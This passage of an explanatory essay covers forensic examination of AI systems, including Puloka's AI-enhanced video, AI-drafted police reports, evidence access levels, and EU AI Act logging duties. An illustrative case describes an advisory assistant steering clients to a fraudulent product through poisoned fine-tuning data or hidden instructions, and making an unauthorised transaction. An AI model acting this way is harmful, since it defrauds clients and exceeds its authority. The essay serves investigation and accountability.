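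She can instead read a random sample of the rows the model rejected. If she reads 300 and finds nothing relevant, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejected rows are relevant. Among 100,000 rejected rows, that could still be nearly 1,000, and a single message may decide a case. Tests on phones with known contents, like those by Das and colleagues, can reveal which kinds of evidence the model tends to miss, so that she can search for them herself.

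If the examiner reads the model's conclusion before checking the evidence herself, it may influence her, as background information influenced Sunde and Dror's examiners. For the invoices, she should write down the amounts from a sample of scans before she sees the spreadsheet. A laboratory can test how well she checks by secretly planting a few wrong amounts in the model's output and counting how many she catches. This would be a proficiency test of the examiner and the model together, which is closer to the real work than testing either alone.

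## AI-enhanced images and AI-written police reports

In criminal cases, courts and legislators have already had to deal with videos that a model sharpened and a lawyer offered as evidence, and with police reports that a model drafted and an officer signed. Both are usually made from a recording that somebody can check them against, which makes them more like the 200 scanned invoices than the email the agent sent.

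### Filters and upscalers

More than 80% of American court cases depend to some degree on video, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), and courts lack clear guidelines for using it as evidence. Footage is often small and blurry, so examiners enlarge it. Every method of enlarging a picture adds pixels that the camera didn't record, but the methods differ in where those pixels' values come from.

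Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 40 and 200, and an examiner wants the picture four times as wide. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, repeats each pixel and gives 40, 40, 40, 40, 200, 200, 200, 200. Bilinear interpolation draws a straight line between the two values, so the new pixels between them are 80, 120 and 160. Bicubic interpolation fits a smooth curve through more of the surrounding pixels. The results look blocky or soft, but another examiner who knows the method and the scale can calculate every value from the original. The work therefore meets SWGDE's condition that a comparably trained person can follow the steps.

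A generative upscaler fills in a blurred patch with the kind of fine detail that usually goes with such patches in the many other pictures it was trained on. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers, Resch distinguishes standard formulas, which use only the pixels the camera captured, from generative models, which also use patterns from other pictures.

The missing detail can be impossible to recover. A camera pixel records roughly the average brightness of the small area it covers. If the value is 100, the left and right halves of that area might have been 0 and 200, 200 and 0, or both 100. All three produce the same value, so nobody can determine from that pixel alone which was there. A generative model fills in whichever pattern best fits what it learned in training.

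Making the picture look realistic also makes it less accurate on average. Suppose only the first two patterns are possible and they are equally likely. A blurry answer of 100 for each half is always off by 100, so its average squared error is 100² = 10,000. A model that has to produce a realistic picture chooses one of the two patterns. If it chooses at random, it is exactly right half the time and off by 200 the other half, for an average squared error of

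½ × 0² + ½ × 200² = 20,000,

which is twice as large. Resch cites a more general proof from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which used a different measure. It found that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty already inherent in the problem. For a jury, the main danger is that the blurry picture looks uncertain, whereas the sharp one looks equally convincing when it is wrong.

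An examiner can run a partial check by shrinking the enhanced picture back to its original size. If the shrunken version clearly differs from the original, the enhancement is inconsistent with what the camera recorded. A match proves much less, because both patterns in the example shrink back to 100.

The International Documentary Association describes an AI-enhanced still of a shooting in Minneapolis, made from blurry bystander footage, that circulated widely. The added detail led some people to believe that Alex Pretti was holding a gun, when he was holding a phone.

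### State of Washington v. Puloka

The leading American ruling on AI-enhanced video came in the case of Joshua Puloka, whom the state charged with three counts of murder after a 2021 shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, near Seattle. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the defence argued that the video would show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he fired in self-defence. The court had already admitted the original video, and his lawyers wanted the jury to see an enhanced version too.

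Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993, made the enhanced version. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he enhanced seven videos in all. He ran the iPhone video through an AI tool from Topaz Labs and processed it further in Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the source video was blurry and low-resolution, with blocky edges, and that Topaz had added sharpness and definition and smoothed the edges.

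Racherbaeumer acknowledged that he had no forensic training and did not know what videos Topaz had used to train its models or whether the models were generative. He also agreed that the algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said that Topaz had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. He added that it had changed the shapes and colours of objects and removed artifacts that an analyst would want to examine.

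Some of those artifacts come from the way phones compress video. To save space, a phone stores some frames whole and the others mainly as changes from nearby frames. An analyst needs to know how the phone stored each frame, because part of a reconstructed frame may come from a different moment. In a ten-second video of a shooting, that could affect who seems to move first. Fredericks testified that the enhanced version made this analysis impossible.

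He contrasted Topaz with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement, which forensic analysts have used for decades and can reproduce in several programs. The 16-fold increase in pixels he cited counts less against Topaz than it seems to, since bicubic enlargement to the same size would also add 15 of every 16 pixels. The stronger objection was that nobody in court could explain how Topaz had chosen the added pixels' values.

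The judge excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Washington follows the Frye standard, under which a new scientific method must have gained general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* sets out the reasoning:

- The technique was new in criminal trials, so the defence had to prove that the relevant community accepted it.
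- That community was forensic video analysts. They had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.
- The defence offered no appellate decision or publication that approved of such evidence.
- The video also failed Washington's Rule 702, which requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful.

The judge also applied Rule 403, which lets a court exclude relevant evidence that is too likely to mislead. Resch quotes the finding that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and instead shows what the model "thinks" should be there. Admitting the video would have risked a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

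A spokesperson for Topaz Labs, which makes the software, told NBC News that the company "strongly" recommends against using it for forensic or legal purposes.

The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. The court sentenced him to life without parole that June. The exclusion probably hurt the defence less than it might have, because the defence's other expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on the original video.

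### Would better notes have helped?

Racherbaeumer could have answered part of the objection with better documentation. If he had recorded the software version, every setting and the seed, and kept the machine, another analyst might have been able to reproduce the file, as Conde and colleagues did with image generators.

That would have weakened the finding that analysts couldn't reproduce the result, but the judge would still have had good reason to exclude the video. If the model turns a phone into a gun, a perfect record of its settings only lets other people reproduce the error. Anyone who wants to rely on such a tool also has to test it on footage whose contents are already known. For example, a laboratory could film people holding phones, tools and guns, reduce the quality to match the case video, and count how often the upscaler produces the wrong object. Resch writes that most consumer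 enhancement tools have never been validated for forensic use.

He advises defence lawyers to ask for the whole processing chain, including the logs, and to find out whether the examiner made other attempts and, if so, why she chose this one. He also suggests asking for the result of a standard method, which would show whether the incriminating detail appears without AI.

Some generative enhancement leaves visible signs, such as waxy skin, tattoos or lettering that change shape between frames, and white teeth in a mouth that was closed in the original. A lawyer can look for these signs without access to the software, but Resch warns that a video without them may still have been enhanced.

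### Rulings and guidance since Puloka

Puloka is a trial judge's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published American decision that had approved generative AI-enhanced video as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed the Puloka ruling. With so few rulings, another court might still admit such a video, particularly if a better-prepared expert presented it.

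Examiners who look to SWGDE for legal support will find little on AI. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations*, approved in November 2025, is meant to help them defend their work in court. It defines enhancement as any deliberate alteration intended to improve how an image, or a feature in it, looks. That covers both a brightness filter and Topaz. But the document doesn't discuss AI enhancement or list Puloka, and the three cases it cites in support of enhancement are all from before 2023:

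- In *United States v. Seifert* (2006), a federal appeals court discussed the admissibility of image enhancement in general.
- In *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates, because an electronic process had produced them and they accurately reproduced the original.
- In *Commonwealth v. Auker* (1996), a Pennsylvania court approved testimony from a Chevrolet representative who had used enhanced images to identify a vehicle's make and model.

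*Fisher* could help the opponents of generative enhancement more than its supporters. Under the federal rules, a court generally admits a duplicate as readily as the original, but the duplicate must reproduce the original accurately. Resch suggests arguing that a picture with added and missing detail is a reconstruction, not a duplicate. The party offering it would then have to justify it another way, usually as expert evidence, and defend the software's reliability.

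In its separate guidance on resizing, which Fredericks relied on, SWGDE warns that with machine-learning methods "it can be challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately. An examiner preparing to defend or challenge an upscaled video should read that guidance alongside the list of cases.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Puloka's lawyers called a witness whom the prosecution could question about the software, but federal rule-makers have been more concerned about AI output presented without an expert. Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives an example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). No American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. An expert who relied on ChatGPT would have to show that it was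 reliable, but the officer isn't testifying as an expert.

Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying the reliability requirements for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The rule was open for public comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that a few commentators saw no problem to solve yet, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

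Rule 707 is still a draft. The advisory committee rewrote it at its meeting on 7 May 2026 but decided not to propose the new version for public comment. The Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, took no action in June. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

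The revised draft is still useful because it indicates what federal judges might look for. It covers "artificial intelligence" rather than all machine output. It requires notice to the other side and, except in unusual cases, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note lists points for a court to consider, including what records the system keeps, what it deletes and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited".

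Because of the word "or", a hosted model that can't repeat its output exactly might still satisfy a judge if it left a good enough record. The draft note advises courts to exclude the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert could overcome this by describing the training and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. Courts would then be treating AI output much as laboratories treat methods that depend on human judgement.

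Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and he would extend that restriction, with its exceptions, to what an AI told them. The committee considers the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal would stop the officer in his example from simply repeating ChatGPT's conclusion. Some of the exceptions seem harder to apply to AI. For example, courts admit what a person blurts out in shock partly because the person had no time to invent a lie, and a model has no equivalent state.

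Rule 707 would not have changed the result in Puloka, because that was a state case with expert witnesses. The rule probably wouldn't cover most AI-written police reports either. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and an officer's account of an arrest is mostly ordinary witness evidence.

### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, one of the largest suppliers of body cameras to American police, sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer is then supposed to correct the draft, add anything missing and sign it.

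The software drafts the report from audio, so a gesture can appear in it only if someone mentioned it aloud. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also warns that the model may miss sarcasm or misunderstand slang and languages other than English. Officers are supposed to correct these mistakes, but EFF expects many to defer to the software. The King County prosecutor, whose office had opposed the enhanced video in Puloka, barred local officers from using Draft One out of concern that it was unreliable.

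EFF investigated the product in 2025 and concluded that its design obscured which parts of a finished report came from the AI. The software did not keep the first draft, so once an officer had edited the text, nobody could separate her words from the model's. If her testimony at trial contradicts the report, she can say that the AI wrote the conflicting sentence and she failed to correct it. That explanation admits only carelessness, which is much less serious than lying, and the defence can't test it without the draft.

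EFF was campaigning for a law against this practice, so it had reason to present the product unfavourably. Police departments could also argue for discarding drafts, because each one is another document to disclose to the defence, and a lawyer could embarrass an officer with a mistake she had noticed and corrected. But forensic examiners have to keep their working notes despite the same objection.

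### California Penal Code section 13663

California's legislature passed SB 524, a bill on AI-written police reports, in September 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) lists the state's public defenders' association as the bill's source and two sheriffs' offices as its opponents. The Assembly narrowed the audit trail requirement, so descriptions of earlier versions can make the law sound stronger than it is. The enacted text is California Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026.

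**Disclosure (subdivision a).** Every law enforcement agency must have a policy requiring AI-written reports to identify each AI program used. The report must also state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." Both can appear on each page or in the body of the report. The bill's author had complained that readers couldn't tell which version of the software an officer had used, but the enacted text does not mention versions.

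**Signature.** Subdivision (a) also requires the person who prepared the report to sign it, verifying that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. An officer can still say that the AI wrote a false sentence, but she then has to explain why she signed the report.

Under subdivision (b), the agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI. Drafts do not count as the officer's statement, which addresses the concern that a lawyer might attribute the model's mistakes to the officer.

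Subdivision (c) requires the agency to keep, for the same period, an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used to create the report. This is much less than ACPO's third principle requires. The law does not require the agency to record the transcript, the instructions given to the model, its version or settings, or the officer's edits. The audit trail only has to identify the footage, and other rules determine whether the footage itself is kept.

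Subdivision (d) lets a vendor such as Axon use an agency's information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order. But a broad exception lets the vendor access the data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system.

The definitions in subdivision (e) cover systems that draft a report from car or body camera recordings and systems that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. An officer who typed her notes into an ordinary chatbot might therefore fall outside the law. Federal agents would too, because the law applies only to state and local agencies. The section sets no penalty for breaking these rules and does not require courts to exclude a report that violates them.

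EFF said that Draft One did not comply with the bill and that Axon would have to redesign it. Utah's 2025 law resembles the first part of California's. It requires a disclaimer on AI-written reports and requires the author to certify that she has checked the report for accuracy. The disclaimer alerts defence lawyers to ask questions, some of which they could answer if they had a saved draft.

### What a defendant can check

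Suppose an officer stops a man with an expensive bicycle and asks whether it is his. The man answers sarcastically, "No, obviously I stole it." The signed report reads, "The suspect stated that he had stolen the bicycle."

Under California's law, the defence can ask for the first draft. If it contains the same sentence, the model probably misunderstood the joke and the officer failed to correct it. If the draft reads "The suspect joked that he had stolen the bicycle", somebody removed the reference to joking, and counsel can ask the officer why. Before this law existed, the two cases could look identical. In both cases, the recording is the best evidence of what the man said and how he said it.

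| Question | What the defence needs | Does section 13663 provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI? | The audit trail | Yes |
| What did the officer change? | The first draft and the signed report | Yes, if she worked from the first draft |
| What did the man say? | The recording | It identifies the recording but does not require the agency to keep it |
| Did the software mishear him or misunderstand him? | The transcript | No |
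| Would the software write the same sentence again? | The same model, settings and input | No |

The second row has a limitation, because the agency has to keep only the first draft even if the officer had the software write two more. The joke might have disappeared in the third draft, which she then signed unchanged. Comparing the first draft with the signed report would make it look as if she had removed the joke herself. An agency can avoid this by keeping every draft, which would take up very little space compared with the video.

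The law does not require the draft to be reproducible. This matters little for the bicycle sentence. If the defence could re-run the software ten times and nine of the drafts correctly presented the remark as a joke, that would suggest an unlucky mistake, but it would not change what the man said or the fact that the officer signed the report.

The saved draft is less helpful for events the camera didn't capture. If the officer adds that the man clenched his fists, the defence can see that the sentence isn't in the draft, but it may still be true, since part of her job is to add what the microphone missed. Re-running the model wouldn't help either, because it would use the same audio.

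The draft may also influence the officer's memory of the arrest, just as a model's conclusion can influence an examiner who reads it before examining the evidence. The defence can see the draft, but nobody can recover what the officer would have written without it. California's law doesn't require officers to write or dictate their own short account before opening the draft.

Reproducibility matters more when the defence wants to challenge the software itself, for example by showing that it often misunderstands a particular dialect. A public defender's office could gather some of this evidence by comparing first drafts from many cases with the recordings. If it checked 300 drafts and found no invented confessions, the 3/n rule would put the rate of invented confessions below about 1%. But that rate would be an average across the software versions the police had used. If an update in June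 had made the software worse at recognising sarcasm, the office might notice more errors in later reports, but it would have to ask Axon or the police which version had produced each one.

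## Who keeps the record and who may examine it

A public defender who has to ask Axon which version of its software wrote a report depends on the company whose product she is challenging. ACPO's third principle relies on an independent examiner having access to the material. For a seized laptop, the police can provide that access by giving the defence's expert a copy of the disk. After an AI incident, several companies usually hold parts of the material, and the person harmed may hold none of it.

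The Horizon cases show the harm that can result when people cannot properly examine a computer system whose records are used against them. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters had little means of examining Horizon, so they could not rebut the presumption.

### Weights, logs or transcripts

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigator's access matters more than the type of AI system, because access limits what she can collect, preserve, conclude and report. They distinguish three levels of access.

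| Access | What the investigator has | Who typically has it | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | The weights, the training data and the process that produced the model | The model's developer | A detailed account of the cause |
| Grey box | Logs, instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and settings, but no weights or training data | A company that runs somebody else's model | A partial reconstruction, with probable causes |
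| Black box | Inputs, outputs, timing and a version name | A regulator or an outside response team | How the system behaves, with low confidence about why |

If the building firm kept a full log, it has grey-box access to its invoice agent. It can show that the model proposed £7,140 after opening scan 88, and it can re-run the saved context window with and without the price list. It can't find out whether something in the training data makes the model misread smudged digits. The client has even less than black-box access, since it received one email and can't test the agent with new invoices.

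But the client also has copies of the invoices, and anyone who adds them up can tell whether the total is wrong. Poor access to the record then mainly limits what an outsider can learn about the cause of an error. It does more harm when the output can't be checked against anything, as with advice to buy a financial product.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the three levels as shorthand, because real access is often incomplete. An investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions. For example, an OpenClaw user has the transcripts but not the context windows.

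An investigator with black-box access can try to learn more by building a surrogate, a model that imitates the real one, and studying that. Even if the surrogate gives the same advice as the real system on 95 of 100 test questions, it may reach that advice in a different way, so a fault in the surrogate may not exist in the original. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the uncertainty of such findings as an open research problem.

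### What disappears first

Examiners try to collect the most short-lived evidence first. RFC 3227, an internet guideline, puts a computer's processor state and memory ahead of its disks, and archived copies last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems, starting with what disappears soonest:

1. **Accelerator memory**, which holds the model's calculations while it runs. The next request may overwrite it.
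2. **The context window.** Unless the software saves it, it usually disappears with the request.
3. **Network traffic and tool calls in transit.** Somebody has to be capturing them at the time.
4. **The server's ordinary memory**, including the state of the agent program. Examiners can copy it in principle, but they lack good tools for interpreting what they find.
5. **Serving logs**, if the operator turned logging on.
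6. **Retrieval stores**, the collections of documents in which the system looks things up. They change whenever somebody adds or removes a document.
7. **Saved tool calls and the agent's notes.**
8. **Weights**, including saved earlier versions of the model.
9. **Training data** and the records of how the developer made the model.

An investigator who arrives a week later will find almost nothing from the first three layers unless someone arranged to record them. The last two layers survive, but they normally stay with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion, in which the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party it harms first.

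OpenClaw fits part of this order, since its runtime logs (the fifth layer) can disappear long before its transcripts (the seventh).

The eighth layer is less stable for a customer than the list suggests. Weights are durable for the provider that holds them, but a customer loses access when the provider retires the model, while the customer's own log may last for years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking for the provider's cooperation early, so the building firm should ask its provider to preserve the March model before spending a week copying its own files, which are less urgent.

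The inversion also applies more to some faults than to others. Training data may be the best evidence when somebody has tampered with a model. But the scan and the context window are far more useful for explaining a single misread invoice, and the firm could have kept both without anyone's permission.

### The financial adviser

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the three levels to their invented case of the financial advisory firm whose assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The assistant runs on another company's model. It can consult a retrieval store and the customer's history, and carry out transactions after automatic policy checks. After several weeks, it also makes an unauthorised transaction.

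The cause may be bad examples that somebody planted in the data used for fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular job. It may also be a corrupt document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in a text the assistant read. The provider may have changed the model, or the transaction tool may have had weak authorisation.

**The provider** has the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training settings. It traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples using training data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence.

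The advisory firm freezes its retrieval store and exports its logs with hashes and timestamps. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the policy checks ran as configured. Confidence in these findings is medium.

**The regulator** starts with the outputs people have reported and whatever the firm hands over. It can use a surrogate to show that the harmful advice was systematic. But it can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in what the model read, and the provider has since updated the model, so the regulator has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause.

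These grades measure access, but ACPO's third principle also requires independence, and here the provider has the best access and is also a suspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe training data attribution as an indicator rather than automatic proof, because on large models it is approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The provider's finding in this story is believable mostly because it goes against the provider's own interest. If the provider had blamed the firm's retrieval store instead, nobody else could have checked the finding, because only the provider had the weights.

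The firm's test is also open to doubt because its result clears the firm's own document. And if the firm ran the test after the provider's update, it tested a different model, so the document might still have caused the behaviour in the old one.

Complaints would also exaggerate how often the assistant recommended the product, because clients report the advice that harmed them. To calculate the rate, the regulator needs the firm's complete logs or a random sample of them.

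The three sets of findings are much more useful together. If the document can't explain the behaviour and the fine-tuning data can, two parties with different interests have reached compatible results. But there is no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider, so the comparison depends on the provider's cooperation. The story is only an illustration. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tested it on real investigations.

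### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records on high-risk AI systems, and it divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the invoice case, the system's provider would be the company that sold the agent, even if another company developed the model, and the building firm would be the deployer.

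Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending regulation changing the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

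The table combines the new dates with the duties in Articles 12, 19, 26 and 73 of the Act. The text of these articles comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 12* and *Article 73*), RGPD (*Article 19*) and the European Commission (*Article 26*).

| Article | Who | Duty | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
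| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months | As Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months | As Article 12 |
| 26 | Deployer | Tell the provider about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | As Article 12 |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the national authority | Normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 |

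The 2027 date applies to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Many older systems will be exempt from these duties, because the high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a company lawfully sells even one unit in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without the new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

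Article 12 is vague about what goes into the log. It requires the log to include events relevant to finding risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An examiner could use them to investigate a false match, but they would not help her count missed matches, because the list does not include inputs that matched nobody.

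Six months is also short for a dispute. If the Act had applied to the building firm's log from March and the firm had kept it only for the minimum period, the log would have been gone by the end of September, before the client's expert began her tests in November. The period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could argue that financial records need longer. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can also change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law, so the advisory firm might well have kept its logs for longer.

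Neither company clearly falls under these rules, though. The invoice agent and an assistant that recommends investments may not fit any area in Annex III. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have the advisory firm file a serious incident report but don't discuss whether the rules apply to it.

### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, ten days if somebody has died, or two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the deployer takes on these duties.

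The provider must then investigate, under a rule close to ACPO's first principle. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This is weaker than the forensic rule because the article does not expressly require the provider to keep an unaltered copy once it has informed the authorities. The rule also might not cover a routine model update, which may not count as an investigation.

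It is unclear how much Article 73 currently requires. The amendment did not change its start date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Until December 2027, a provider could argue that none of its systems is officially high-risk and that it has nothing to report.

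The guidance is late too. Article 73 required it by August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on a draft that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, written after the amendment's publication, the final version had not appeared and several member states had not yet appointed the authorities to supervise AI systems.

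Where an authority exists, it can have more direct access to the evidence than the regulator in the adviser story. Cuatrecasas describes new powers for the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to demand information and carry out on-site inspections. The AI Office alone is responsible for a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. This doesn't apply to systems that financial institutions use under sectoral rules, so the advisory firm would answer to another authority.

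None of the four articles gives an injured customer the right to see the logs. The amendment lets a company under investigation see the AI Office's file, on negotiated terms that protect business secrets. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the national authority for documents. A client who lost money on the fraudulent product would have to persuade one of these authorities to act, or ask a court to order disclosure.

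### The ISO/IEC logging standard

Technical standards may supply the detail missing from Article 12. ISO and IEC are preparing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. A Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*, gives 11 February 2026 as the closing date for voting on the draft. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the text had reached the final-draft stage.

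It is less clear whether ISO and IEC have since published the standard. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, calls it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication in 2026, but lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international text as a final draft too. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave a date of June 2027 for the European version, but that entry is from an earlier stage and the schedule may have changed.

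Following ISO/IEC 24970 would not be enough to show compliance with the Act. Adam Leon Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and a European standard connects it to the law. A company that follows the European standard is presumed to comply. For logging, that standard is EN 18229-1, which was still an earlier draft in June. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says it covers how to implement logging, which events deployers need for monitoring and what the instructions for use should contain.

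Both documents use risk management to decide what to log: a company works out what could go wrong, then records the events that would reveal it. This approach is sensible for monitoring, but an examiner often needs details that nobody had linked to a risk. If the agent's vendor had listed misread digits as a risk but overlooked stale supplier prices, the log might contain every amount but no copy of the price list.

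People drafting standards have been aware that logs can serve as evidence. BSI, the British standards body, published an early proposal for this work that suggested cooperating with the ISO committee on archives and records management, partly because of "the evidential value of logging".

### Making AI systems examinable

In *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, digital forensics researcher Mark Scanlon (2026) argues for forensic readiness in AI systems. He wants regulators to ensure that investigators can examine AI systems and that the systems comply with digital forensic principles. He also wants forensic specialists to help define what makes an AI system's record useful as evidence.

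His agenda includes research into the traces left by AI apps and by models that people run on their own machines, much as Gruber and Hilgert did for OpenClaw. It also covers how providers disclose what they hold. This addresses the problem in the adviser story, where the regulator has no standard way to ask for the provider's evidence.

The privacy objection is that a system designed to be examined has to keep more information about its users. In the invoice case, an expert needs only a few log entries and one context window. In the adviser case, an examiner can show that the steering was systematic only by reading conversations with many clients who have no part in the dispute. Even with names removed, a client may be identifiable from a conversation that describes their salary, divorce and pension.

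The best reply is to separate keeping the data from showing it. The examiner can read the conversations on the firm's premises and report only how many clients received the advice, and the other side's expert can check the same sample under the same conditions. This limits how far the data spreads, but it doesn't remove the risk of someone stealing a log that need not have existed. A fixed deletion date, with an exception for open disputes, would reduce that risk.

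Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an examination altogether. The client's expert doesn't need a copy of the weights. She can give the provider scan 88 and the saved context window, watch it run the March model 60 times, and leave with only the 60 amounts the model produces. Model version attestation would show her that the provider hadn't substituted another model. The amendment to the AI Act takes a similar approach to disputes over business secrets. If the parties can't agree on what the company under investigation may see, the AI Office decides, and it can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

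Supervised access makes it harder to repeat an examination. A second expert can check the first one's work only if the provider grants her access too, and the provider may be less willing if the first result was embarrassing. Any agreement for supervised access should include the same access for the other side's expert.

The cost depends on what a company has to keep. Recording tool calls is cheap, as the Agent Flight Recorder tests showed. Storing old models isn't very expensive either. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, a provider could store 20 old versions for

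20 × 2 × $25 = $1,000 a month.

Running old versions costs much more than storing them, because a model of that size needs several GPUs. But the provider would have to load an old version only when somebody had a good reason to test it. The provider would also have to keep the matching software, which takes up little space but requires some care.

Staff time is a more serious expense, particularly for a small building firm where nobody knows what a hash chain is. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider adoption harder than design and want forensic readiness to be cheap and on by default. Most firms probably won't configure logging themselves, but they have very little to do if the agent arrives with full logging turned on.

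A company may also object, less respectably, because a complete record can be used against it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count logging practices that suppress useful traces as one way to obstruct an investigation. To counter this, contracts could require an arbitrator to resolve any resulting doubt in the other side's favour when a company fails to keep a record it promised to keep.

### Who answers for the record

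ACPO's fourth principle makes the person in charge of an investigation responsible for following the rules. This works for evidence that already exists when the investigation begins. The expert who investigates the £418,260 in November can be held responsible for how she handles the log, but not for the failure to save the context window in March.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, give the reason why one name is hard to find. What an agent does often results from an interaction between models, tools, policies, stored memory, people and other agents. They call for clear boundaries of responsibility throughout the system's life. In the invoice case, the boundaries could follow control:

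| Part of the record | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The instruction and any approval | The employee, on the firm's behalf |
| The scans, the price list and the spreadsheet | The building firm |
| The event log and context windows | The firm or the agent's vendor, depending on whose computer stores them |
| The weights, serving settings and version history | The model's provider |

The AI Act divides responsibility in much the same way, since providers and deployers each keep the logs "under their control". Both can comply and still leave a gap in the record. The vendor may assume the firm saves the context windows, and the firm may not know they exist. Article 19 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, which may be the vendor, so the company that developed the model may have no duty under it.

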